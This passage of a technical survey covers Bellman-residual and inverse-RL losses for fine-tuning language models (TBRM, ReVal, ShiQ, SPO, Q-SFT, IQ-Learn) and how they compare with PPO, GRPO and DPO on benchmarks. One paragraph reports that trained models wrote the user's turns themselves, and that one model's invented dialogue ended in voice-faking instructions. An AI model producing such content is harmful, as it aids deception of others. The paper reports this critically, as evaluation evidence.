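The columns are log u and u − 1 for the same ratio u, so they are nearly equal when u is close to 1. Further from 1, the squared residual lowers the probability of bad responses more strongly than cross-entropy does, while cross-entropy raises the probability of good ones more strongly.

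### Equivalence with policy gradients

When the responses come from the current model, the expected gradient of the squared residual is a policy gradient. To show this, we differentiate KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) δ(y). One part of the result is E[δ ∇log π_θ], and the other is E[∇log π_θ], which is zero because probabilities sum to one. With the sampling distribution held fixed, therefore,

∇ ½E[δ²] = E[δ ∇log π_θ] = ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = −∇J/β

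The loss and the divergence have the same gradient here but different values. Near the optimum the values also agree. The average of exp(−δ) over the model's own responses is the sum of π*(y|x), which is 1. Expanding the exponential gives

E[δ] = ½E[δ²] − (1/6)E[δ³] + …

E[δ] is KL(π_θ ‖ π*), so half the mean square of δ approximates the divergence when the residuals are small. The table compares these quantities for the reference model and for the policy that is optimal when β is 2, which is closer to π*.

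| Current policy π | ½E[δ²] | KL(π ‖ π*) | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.231 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Optimal policy for β = 2 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

In practice the prompt value is only an estimate, and in TBRM and ReVal it depends on the same parameters as the policy. Replace V(x)/β by a learned number v. The expected gradient then has two parts:

−∇J/β + (v − J(π_θ)/β) ∇v

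The error in v does not affect the first part, as with a REINFORCE baseline. The second part is the gradient of a squared error in the value, and it moves βv towards J(π_θ), the score of the current policy, rather than towards the soft value V(x). At the reference model in the example, J(π_θ) is 0.896 and V(x) is 1.099. The two are equal only when the policy is optimal.

Schulman and colleagues derived this decomposition for a single choice and extended it to sequences of actions. They wanted to explain why Q-learning can work even though its Q-values are often very inaccurate. Their partial answer was that Q-learning performs policy-gradient updates, which can improve the policy before the values are right. They also built a Q-learning method without a target network, and its learning dynamics on Atari games closely matched those of A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a value network.

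The equality holds only when the responses are sampled from the current policy. With responses from another policy, the squared residual still has its minimum at π* if v can reach the exact value, but its gradient is no longer the gradient of J.

### Likelihood training on RL rollouts

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, policy gradients are closely related to supervised learning. Let q be the current model's chance of success on a prompt, and let π⁺ be its distribution over responses given that they are correct. Then

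∇E[R] = E_π[R ∇log π_θ] = q E_{π⁺}[∇log π_θ]

An ordinary policy-gradient step is therefore q times a supervised step on the model's own correct responses. When the reference is the current model, π* approaches π⁺ as β approaches zero. Minimizing cross-entropy towards a fixed π* keeps the same target throughout training, whereas the policy gradient's target, π⁺, changes with every update.

Reinforcement learning produces many responses, which developers usually discard after use. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved them in order and used them to train a fresh copy of the base model. The original run used MaxRL, a policy-gradient method that divides each prompt's gradient by q. When they repeated the same updates on the saved responses, accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first but fell to nearly zero by step 100. With truncated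 importance weights, the copy's accuracy stayed close to the original run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply.

Their explanation concerns the baseline. Suppose the copy π̂ trains on responses from the original model π_t. For each prompt, the update then follows the gradient of a positive multiple of

−KL(π_t⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π_t ‖ π̂)

The first term moves the copy towards successful responses. The second term, which comes from the baseline, moves the copy away from the model that generated the data. The second term has zero gradient while the two models agree, but it can amplify small numerical differences between them over successive updates.

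A squared residual gives some protection against this. MaxRL's policy gradient gives a wrong response a weight of −q/q = −1, however improbable the response has become in the copy. The squared residual's weight, log π* − log π̂, shrinks toward zero as the response approaches its optimal probability and becomes positive below it. This protection is weak when β is very small. With TBRM's β of 0.002, the optimal log-ratio of a wrong answer can be around −500, so the weight stays negative for almost all of training.

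Sheng and colleagues obtained a much better result by dropping the rewards. They took one ordinary cross-entropy step on each saved batch, treating correct and incorrect responses alike. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way closely followed the original learning curve on four benchmarks over 1,000 steps. The gap in success rates was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, averaged over different numbers of attempts per problem.

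Repeated training on only the last batch also came close to the original run's final performance. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the copy trained on the last batch was 0.9 points behind the final RL model, compared with 71.9 points for the base model. A smaller model, SmolLM2, needed more data for grade-school mathematics. Its gap fell from 5.2 points with one batch to 0.9 with the last 50 batches.

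This works without rewards because training with cross-entropy makes the copy imitate whichever model produced the current data, and the original run had already used the rewards to find better policies, which its responses reflect. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 steps, then returned to about 57% as the copy reached the oldest batches. They conclude that much of the computing effort in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution, and comparatively little into learning it from samples.

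### Q-SFT's weighted cross-entropy

Hong and colleagues' method, Q-SFT, recasts Q-learning as a weighted cross-entropy, so that a language model's token probabilities estimate Q-values directly. They argue that regression on changing value estimates is unstable for large networks, and that adding a newly initialised value output wastes what the model learned in pretraining. Q-SFT assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

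For a token a that appears in the data, the target weight is

B = r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of p̄(a′|s′)/μ(a′|s′)

Here γ is a discount factor, μ is the policy that produced the data, and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model p. The loss is

−B log p(a|s) − Σ_{b≠a} [(1 − B)/(K − 1)] log p(b|s)

where K is the size of the vocabulary. (The paper prints its losses without the minus signs.) A token with a high value keeps most of its weight. For a token with a low value, most of the weight goes in equal shares to all the other tokens.

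Minimising the average loss for a state gives

p(a|s) = μ(a|s) B(s, a) + Σ_{b≠a} μ(b|s) [1 − B(s, b)]/(K − 1)

The last term is small when the vocabulary is large, so p is roughly the data probability times the value, which is why the target divides by μ. Hong and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that p lies between μ(a|s) Q*(s, a) and Q*(s, a) for any token whose Q* is at least 1/(K − 1).

These bounds are far apart for a rare token. If a token has data probability 0.001 and value 0.9, the bounds are 0.0009 and 0.9, and the formula for the minimiser puts p close to the lower one. This affects the final policy, which is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(c p(a|s)) for some constant c. A common token with data probability 0.9 and value 0.5 has a p of about 0.45, so it gets a much larger boost than the rare but better token. Using p/μ in the exponent would avoid this bias, but it requires dividing by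 very small estimated probabilities.

Unlike the soft Q-learning losses, Q-SFT uses an ordinary maximum in its target, so path consistency does not apply, and training needs a target network. Q-SFT also needs two models to generate text, one for μ and one for p.

Most of the text experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, where the player loses a point for each wrong question, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, ILQL (an earlier Q-learning method) −14.2, and supervised fine-tuning −17.3. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Q-SFT scored 0.63 and supervised fine-tuning 0.55. In the word game Wordle, ILQL scored slightly higher than Q-SFT, −2.08 to −2.11. These results support value-based training on fixed data from weak players, but only for models that are small by current standards.

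### Inverse soft Q-learning

The methods so far start from a known reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, such as human-written answers, so it needs no preference labels or scores. The version that leads to a loss on logits is IQ-Learn, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed for control tasks and Atari games.

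A good explanation gives the demonstrations a higher total reward than other policies could obtain. The maximum-entropy form of this problem, without discounting, is to choose a reward function r that maximises

E_D[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] − max over π of (E_π[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] + H(π)) − λ E_D[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)²]

E_D is an average over demonstrations, H(π) is the entropy of the policy's responses, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight of a penalty on large rewards. This λ is unrelated to the λ in λ-returns. The problem contains no reference model, and the entropy has weight 1.

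Solved directly, this problem would require a full round of reinforcement learning for every candidate reward. Garg and colleagues avoid the inner round by searching over soft Q-values instead. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, a plain softmax of the soft Q-values is the best policy, and the soft value is their log-sum-exp. A language model's logits ℓ can therefore serve as soft Q-values, with v_ℓ as the soft value. Inverting the soft Bellman equation, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the reward for which these logits are optimal:

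r_ℓ(s_t, a_t) = ℓ(s_t, a_t) − v_ℓ(s_{t+1}) = log π_ℓ(a_t|s_t) + v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ℓ(s_{t+1})

This is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Because rewards and soft Q-values correspond one to one, a search over logits covers all possible rewards.

Adding up the implied rewards of one response cancels the intermediate values:

Σ_t r_ℓ(s_t, a_t) = log π_ℓ(y|x) + v_ℓ(x)

The inner maximum in the problem is the soft value of the prompt, v_ℓ(x). Subtracting it leaves only the log-likelihood of the demonstration. With the sign reversed, the whole problem becomes

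L(ℓ) = E_D Σ_t [−log π_ℓ(a_t|s_t) + λ (log π_ℓ(a_t|s_t) + v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ℓ(s_{t+1}))²]

The first term is the cross-entropy used in ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when λ = 0. The second term is the temporal-difference penalty, which squares the reward implied by the logits. This penalty is also the squared one-step Bellman residual for a task in which every reward is zero. It regularises training but is unrelated to the KL penalty, because it measures the size of the implied rewards rather than the distance from a reference model.

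*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the loss and applied it to language models. Several of its equations are printed with λ where the discount factor γ should be, and its formula for the χ² penalty has the wrong sign on the quadratic term. Correcting both errors gives the same loss with λ/4 in place of the paper's λ, which changes only the scale of λ.

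### The effect of the temporal-difference penalty

Garg and colleagues show that penalising squared rewards minimises a χ²-divergence between the model and the demonstrations, with an entropy bonus for the model. A larger λ gives entropy relatively more influence. When a response is a single token, the log-partition can take the value that minimises the penalty, which leaves λ times the variance of log π_ℓ over the demonstrations. If demonstrators choose *a* 75% of the time, ordinary fine-tuning gives *a* a probability of 75%, while the optimal probability under the penalised objective with λ = 0.5 is 64%.

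The penalty no longer affects the best policy when each prompt has only one demonstration, as in many fine-tuning datasets, and each logit is a separate parameter. The model can then set v_ℓ(s) to minus the log-probability of the rest of the demonstration, which makes every implied reward zero without constraining the token probabilities. In a real network, the penalty can affect the policy only through shared parameters, because the network has to predict v_ℓ(s) from the text so far alone.

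An ordinary entropy bonus at each token lacks this property. It always rewards the model for moving probability to tokens that no demonstrator chose, and most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at any given position. This may explain why the two regularisers performed so differently in the experiments.

### Experiments with T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Both model families are from an earlier generation. The tasks were summarising news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TLDR), solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and translating English to German (WMT22). They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between different outputs of the same model.

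The penalty improved task performance slightly and diversity more on the T5 tasks. Adding an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood also made outputs more varied, but it hurt accuracy much more. On XSUM, an entropy weight of 0.1 ruined the large T5 model's summaries. The penalty also prevented overfitting on small subsets of XSUM, where plain maximum likelihood got worse with more training.

In translation experiments without the model's own outputs added to the data, all seven positive values of λ tested (between 0.05 and 1) beat λ = 0. The value that did best on the development set, 0.5, scored 34.63 BLEU on the test set, compared with 32.34 for maximum likelihood. The task favoured a regulariser because maximum likelihood was overfitting and needed early stopping.

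The extra computation is modest because the logits already contain v_ℓ. The average times per update, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| With the temporal-difference penalty | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating one batch of responses | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

GAIL, an older method that trains a second network to distinguish the model's responses from demonstrations, was hard to stabilise, especially with PaLM 2. The penalty added 4% to the update time for the smallest model and 44% and 31% for the larger ones. The true increase is probably smaller, because the maximum-likelihood runs used smaller batches.

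Mixing the model's own responses into the training data increased diversity for T5-base on GSM8K but barely improved accuracy, and it required generating text during training. The proposed explanation is that a language model can never return to an earlier state after a wrong token, so training on its own mistakes helps it less than it would help a robot. In a toy navigation task where the agent could recover from mistakes, adding data generated during training raised the success rate by more than 11%.

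### Do the implied rewards measure quality?

If the logits imply a reward, that reward might help in later training. Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether responses with a higher total implied reward also scored better on each task, and the table gives the rank correlations. The models were trained with 10% of their own responses mixed into the data, so the results do not cover purely offline training.

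| Task and measure | With the penalty | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. The improvement is large for summaries and small for mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number.

These correlations are less informative than they look. Without discounting, a response's total implied reward is log π_ℓ(y|x) + v_ℓ(x), so the rewards of two answers to the same prompt differ only because of their log-probabilities, which any language model provides. The correlations compare responses across a whole validation set, so much of the gain may come from v_ℓ(x), which can reflect how hard a prompt is or how long its answers are. Maximum likelihood leaves v_ℓ(x) at an arbitrary level, which would by itself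 make the correlations for maximum likelihood poor. Comparing several answers to each prompt would show whether the penalty helps tell good answers from bad ones.

Clavier and colleagues correct for the same arbitrary level in ShiQ. Wulfmeier and colleagues recognised the problem but found that their runs did not need a correction. The likelihood term may have helped, because it keeps training the policy while the levels adjust.

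### Recovering rewards from ordinary fine-tuning

Several later papers apply the inverse soft Bellman operator to models trained without any penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result that next-token training produces the optimal Q-function for an inverse reinforcement learning problem, provided the training text comes from near-optimal experts. The 2025 work calls the corresponding reward "endogenous". *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and describes the reward in a pretrained model's logits as a measure of the logical consistency of its data.

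Even an untrained network's logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward, so the mathematics does not support such a strong interpretation. That reward also changes when a constant is added to all the logits in a state, even though the policy stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that log π is a valid reward for any policy π, with a soft value of zero in every state. What the reward measures depends on the training text, which may be random web pages rather than expert demonstrations.

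Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that rewards from IQ-Learn may not transfer to new environments, because they depend on the dynamics of the training environment and the learned Q-function does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The dependence on dynamics matters less for text, since appending a token works the same way in every task, but the ambiguity in each state remains.

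If developers try to improve a model π using its own recovered reward, log π, maximising that reward plus an entropy bonus returns the same policy. Without the bonus, the best policy always produces the most probable response, which favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoid this by comparing two stages of fine-tuning. Their token reward is the log-probability under the fully fine-tuned model minus that under a checkpoint saved halfway through. They then train the fine-tuned model with REINFORCE on this reward. If a KL penalty of weight β holds the policy near the fine-tuned model π_SFT, the best policy for this reward is proportional to

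π_SFT(y|x) [π_SFT(y|x)/π_half(y|x)]^(1/β)

Training therefore continues in the direction in which the second half of fine-tuning had already moved the model.

They tested four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 demonstrations for fine-tuning and the same prompts for reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained with reinforcement learning won 57% to 67% of comparisons with their fine-tuned starting points. Using log π_SFT alone, without the checkpoint, reduced the win rates to between 44% and 51%, as the bias towards short answers would suggest. Keeping the models' own log-partitions in the reward also lowered the win rates, by up to 7 points, which fits the view that the levels of the log-partitions are arbitrary after ordinary fine-tuning.

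Giving each token its own reward, instead of giving the same total at the end of the response, raised win rates by 1 to 3 points for three models and by 14 points for Mistral 7B. Both versions have the same optimal policy, so the difference comes from how easily training reaches it.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in a recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof requires a strictly positive penalty on rewards, and the bound grows without limit as that penalty approaches zero. Their equivalence between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn assumes no penalty, so the bound does not cover rewards recovered from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

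As in search with a DPO-trained model, the unknown levels do no harm when the task is only to rank responses to one prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use this to adapt a model to a user's preferences without training. They compute each candidate's log-probability twice, once with the user's preference in the prompt and once without. The score is

(1 − c) log π(y|x) + c log π(y|x, preference)

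Setting c above 1 gives the preference more influence than it has by default. The score can also rank partial responses during a search. The score depends on how well the model already captures the stated preference, because the method adds no information about which answers the user would like.

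## How do these losses perform against PPO, GRPO and DPO?

The ShiQ, SPO, TBRM and ReVal papers test their own methods with different models, tasks and baselines, so the published numbers do not show how the four methods rank against each other.

| Method | Models | Tasks | Main baselines | Training responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShiQ | Cohere R7B | chat, tool use | DPO, CoPG, DRO | stored |
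| SPO | Llama 3.1 8B | programming contests | PPO | fresh, or half fresh and half stored |
| TBRM | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | mathematics | PPO, GRPO | fresh |
| ReVal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | mathematics | GRPO, TBRM | fresh and replayed |

The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so we can conclude little about larger ones. Outside ShiQ's chat tests, all the rewards come from automatic checks of answers, programs or function calls, so we can't conclude much about learning from human preferences either.

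PPO uses a value network to estimate each token's advantage, while GRPO computes one advantage for a whole response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. Both clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction.

### Learning from stored responses

ShiQ's simplest test is the three-option choice that Flet-Berliac and colleagues used to test CoPG. The best option makes up only about 7.5% of the stored data, but the optimal policy chooses it 70.5% of the time. ShiQ and CoPG both reached this policy, while DPO did not. Clavier and colleagues report that ShiQ reached it slightly faster than CoPG. Each response is a single choice, so the test doesn't measure credit assignment between tokens.

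In the second test, which does involve a sequence, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and receives a small penalty for every step. The training data combine routes from the optimal policy with random routes. In one version, the only reward is 7 in a corner, and every method learned to collect it. In the other, the rewards are 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the corner. ShiQ first learned to reach the corner and later to collect the intermediate reward as well. DPO and CoPG did not learn to do both reliably.

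CoPG uses only the total reward of each route, whereas ShiQ also uses when each reward arrives. Both losses have essentially the same optimal policy, so CoPG's failure must come from how it learns. The grid therefore gives some evidence that using the timing of rewards helps in a task that a linear network can represent.

For the first language task, Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model R7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained with each method for one pass through the data, using the best of four values of β. Every 50 steps, the model answered 128 validation prompts and a reward model scored the answers. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards with similar KL divergences from the reference model, while DPO and DRO improved the reward less. ShiQ achieved this without using information about which responses were paired.

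ShiQ outperformed a single-network variant of DRO, which minimises the variance of R − βW, but this does not show that it would beat the original DRO. Richemond and colleagues' original method used a second network for the value, and in their own tests it won much less often when it used a single shared network.

On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and DPO reached a similar reward but moved much further from the reference model. DPO learned from rankings while the other two learned from scores, which may explain part of this difference.

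Scores from a reward model are weak evidence for comparing methods that train on rewards of the same kind. The reward model that scored the helpful and harmless answers was trained on the training portion of the data, so a policy could score well by picking up a peculiarity of those data. No human judges compared the answers. Clavier and colleagues print answers to one validation prompt, a request for help with faking a voice for a prank call. Under all four methods, the model wrote the user's next messages as well as its own. After 600 steps, the DRO model's invented conversation ended with instructions for faking a voice. One prompt is little evidence about any method, but average reward curves would not reveal such behaviour.

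### Rewards that arrive during a conversation

ShiQ's advantage was clearest on BFCL-V3, a benchmark where a model calls functions over several turns of a conversation. The benchmark checks whether the calls leave the simulated system in the right state, and the model can earn a reward at every turn. Clavier and colleagues compared ShiQ with versions of DPO and CoPG that use the total reward of a conversation. All three methods improved on the starting model, and ShiQ achieved the highest reward.

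This result agrees with the grid, but it rests on only 200 examples, 160 for training and 40 for testing. If a model got half of 40 pass-or-fail tasks right, the standard error of its score would be about 8 percentage points. The split also left no third set for choosing β. If the 40 test examples were used for that too, the scores of all the methods are somewhat inflated. ShiQ's multi-turn advantage is plausible because ShiQ uses more information, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

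### Mathematics with fresh responses

Yuan and colleagues compared TBRM more directly with PPO and GRPO. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on competition problems with whole-number answers, using 128 prompts per step and the same number of steps for every method. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO used four, so they ran TBRM with one and with four. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of responses per prompt in brackets.

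| Model and method | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 30.8 | 23.8 |
| PPO (1) | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
| TBRM (1) | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| GRPO (4) | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| TBRM (4) | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
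| 7B, before training | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| PPO (1) | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| TBRM (1) | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| GRPO (4) | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| TBRM (4) | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM had the higher average in all four comparisons with the same number of responses per prompt, by 0.8 to 1.3 points, but it trailed on some benchmarks. With one response per prompt, TBRM trailed PPO on OlympiadBench for the smaller model and on AIME24 for the larger one. With four responses, it trailed GRPO on AIME25 and OlympiadBench for the smaller model. TBRM with one response also averaged about a point less than GRPO with four.

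These differences are small compared with the benefit of training, which raised the larger model's average score by 18 points with GRPO and 20 with TBRM. They are also small compared with the noise. AIME24 has 30 problems, so TBRM's 1.6-point lead over GRPO is about half a problem. Yuan and colleagues generated 32 responses to each problem, which still leaves a sampling error of up to about 1.5 points in each score. On MATH500, with one response to each of 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The table has no margins of error and does not show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

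Differences in tuning could also produce a one-point gap. PPO and GRPO used most of their training software's recommended settings, and TBRM's learning rate was at least twice that of PPO's policy. The training reward rose faster under TBRM at the start, especially with the smaller model, as one might expect from a higher learning rate. The safest reading is that TBRM is about as accurate as the two policy-gradient methods on this task. With fresh responses, its expected gradient contains an ordinary policy gradient, so the theory predicts similar results.

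Yuan and colleagues also trained the smaller model with the prompt format of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The smaller model's responses grew longer during training. The trained models checked their work, backtracked after errors and broke problems into parts. This kind of reasoning is common after training with policy gradients but evidently does not require them.

### Programming with one attempt or ten

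Cohen and colleagues found a clearer difference between a Bellman loss and PPO, but which one scores higher depends on the measure. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, for 100,000 steps with 128 responses each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, including tests not shown in the prompt. The scores average results on CodeContests and TACO, another set of programming problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is.

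| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.4% | fell somewhat |
| SPO, fresh responses only | 6.0% | rose steadily, above PPO |
| SPO, half stored responses | 6.3% | rose steadily, highest of the three |

A model can score lower than another on pass@1 but higher on pass@10 if its successes are spread over more problems. Suppose one model always solves 8 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 8% on both measures. Another model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 30 problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 6% on pass@1 but about 27% on pass@10.

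According to Cohen and colleagues, PPO quickly learned to write one solution per problem, so the gap between its two scores shrank. PPO and SPO used the same β and therefore have the same optimal policy, which preserves the variety of the reference model's correct programs. The difference in variety must come from the way each method trains, or from stopping before the optimum. SPO's extra variety is useful to a system that can write ten programs, test them and keep one that works, but PPO is better for someone who wants a single program.

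The PPO baseline was strong, with a pass@1 matching that of an earlier study focused on this task. It used the same KL weight, β, as SPO, but that value may not suit PPO. A larger β might have kept PPO's programs more varied while somewhat lowering pass@1.

### An outside test of TBRM

In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Lianfa Li, who was not involved in developing TBRM, tested it on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters. The comparisons included RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

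| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 76% |
| IPO | 40% | 72% |
| DPO | 45% | 72% |
| RLOO | 51% | 74% |
| TBRM | 55% | 74% |
| TBRM with group subtraction, 100 steps | 56% | 78% |
| TBRM with group subtraction, 150 steps | 46% | 84% |
| TBRM with subtraction and relabelling, 200 steps | 64% | 74% |

Plain TBRM did slightly better than RLOO on pass@1 and equally well on pass@16, which suggests the method is competitive. But during training, its loss oscillated widely without a clear downward trend, and its accuracy peaked at 61%, compared with 66% for RLOO.

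To remedy this, Li subtracted from each response's residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. The new loss gave the squares of these differences a weight of 0.8 to 0.99 and the ordinary TBRM loss the remaining weight. Subtraction cancels the log-partition at the prompt, as it does in CoPG, so most of the new loss no longer depends on the prompt value that TBRM is supposed to learn. The loss then fell steadily, perhaps because the learned prompt value had caused much of the instability. Dividing the residuals by their spread as well, as GRPO does with rewards, made the loss smaller but led training to stall.

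Relabelling takes a failed attempt and changes the target in its prompt to the number the model reached, which makes the attempt a correct solution to a different problem. It raised pass@1 to 64%, but training collapsed if it continued much beyond 200 steps.

The two best figures in the table, 64% on pass@1 and 84% on pass@16, come from different checkpoints and different versions of the method. The comparison with DPO is also uneven, because DPO and IPO started from the base model while the reinforcement learning methods started from one that had already been trained on the game. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* recommends a β of 0.01 to 0.02 in one place and 0.001 in another, so the right choice is unclear. The test is useful mainly as a warning that plain TBRM can be unstable outside the setting in which its developers tuned it.

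### Which parts of the losses matter

Clavier and colleagues ran three ablations of ShiQ, each removing one part of the method to measure what changes. The ablations correspond to the later steps of ShiQ's derivation.

| Change to ShiQ | Helpful and harmless data | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| No shift by the reference log-partition | worse | worse |
| One-step loss instead of whole suffixes | the reward did not spread to earlier tokens | not tested |
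| One square per response, or per turn for tool use | about the same | about the same |

The first two rows support the derivation. Without the shift, the validation loss started much higher, and the model never caught up with the full method. The one-step loss failed for the expected reason. The first step, which lets the trained model generate text without the reference model, was not ablated because that would have taken too many resources.

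The third row is the most surprising, because a separate residual at every token distinguishes ShiQ from TBRM and ReVal, yet it made no visible difference on either language task. In the tool-use test, the simpler version still had one residual per turn, so it also used the timing of the rewards. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ has no reason to do better than this version when rewards come only once per turn. ShiQ's advantage over CoPG and DPO in that test is therefore evidence for using rewards at each turn rather than for a residual at each token.

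Cohen and colleagues found something similar for SPO in programming. Adding targets at every position had no substantial effect with a squared loss and made the results considerably worse with cross-entropy.

Targets estimated from extra continuations did help. Cohen and colleagues placed them at tokens where the chance of success changed sharply, and replaced a quarter of the training data with 50,000 programs that carried these estimates. This improved pass@10 significantly. Training on the same continuations with only a final reward did no better than training on the usual data. The benefit came from condensing the continuations into a value for a particular position, which a loss on final rewards cannot do. Generating the continuations takes extra compute, which a comparison by training steps does not include.

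In shorter ablation runs, a squared loss improved pass@10 faster than cross-entropy or a third loss that applied a sigmoid to the total advantage. SPO's main runs used cross-entropy, so they may understate what the method can do. The ablations were too short to show whether the squared loss would still lead after 100,000 steps or close the gap with PPO on pass@1.

### Memory and time

Dropping the value network saves substantial memory. With the 7-billion-parameter model and one response per prompt, Yuan and colleagues found that TBRM's peak GPU memory use was a third lower than PPO's, and each training step took 22.5% less time. GRPO has no value network either, and TBRM and GRPO needed about the same memory and time with four responses per prompt.

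TBRM with one response per prompt ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four, and its average accuracy was 0.8 points lower for the smaller model and 1.3 points lower for the larger one. Most of the speedup comes from generating a quarter as many responses. GRPO cannot use a single response per prompt because it computes advantages by comparing responses within a group. A policy gradient method with a baseline averaged over the whole batch could do so without a value network. Yuan and colleagues did not compare TBRM with such a method, so the speedup may not be specific to a Bellman loss.

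SPO also saves time because it needs updated weights to be sent between computers less often. In large training runs, some computers update the model and send the new weights to others, which generate responses. PPO needs responses from a recent version of the model, so Cohen and colleagues sent new weights after every batch. SPO worked equally well with new weights after every ten batches, which made training 85% faster. If this means 1.85 times the speed, a run takes 46% less time.

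PPO may also be able to get some of this speed-up. Cohen and colleagues say that methods which need recent responses still train stably when new weights arrive every one to four updates, but in their PPO runs new weights arrived after every update. SPO also has to sample its 800 responses per prompt before training starts. For 10,000 prompts, this adds eight million responses to the 12.8 million a full run trains on.

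### Does the gain come from the Bellman loss or from reusing data?

ReVal combines a whole-response Bellman loss with a buffer of earlier responses, and its reported gains are larger than TBRM's. Wang, Li and colleagues trained two models on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems for 650 rounds, with 128 prompts and eight responses to each. They averaged all scores over 16 responses per question. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, ReVal scored 2.7% higher than GRPO on AIME24 and 4.5% higher on GPQA, which has difficult science questions outside the training domain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 4.3% higher on GPQA.

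With only one response per prompt, ReVal's lead was 4.8% on AIME and 4.6% on GPQA. This comparison is hard to interpret because a single response's reward equals its group's mean, so GRPO's usual formula gives it an advantage of zero. The baseline must have used a different rule, and it may have been much weaker than GRPO with several responses per prompt.

Reusing responses clearly contributes to ReVal's speed, since more frequent replay made learning faster with the loss unchanged. To show why reuse might help, Wang, Li and colleagues first trained a model with GRPO on one problem at a time. The model initially solved the easy problem 68% of the time, the medium one 40% and the hard one 10%. GRPO needed many more steps on the hard problem, and every step required new responses. In an experiment that appears to use the same problems, ReVal with frequent replay reached a comparable level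 4.3 times as fast as GRPO on average.

The comparison with GRPO changes both the loss and the amount of training. ReVal made two updates per round. Wang, Li and colleagues describe GRPO as discarding each batch after use, which usually means one update per round. After 650 rounds, ReVal would then have made about 1,300 updates and GRPO about 650. GRPO might also have benefited from more updates.

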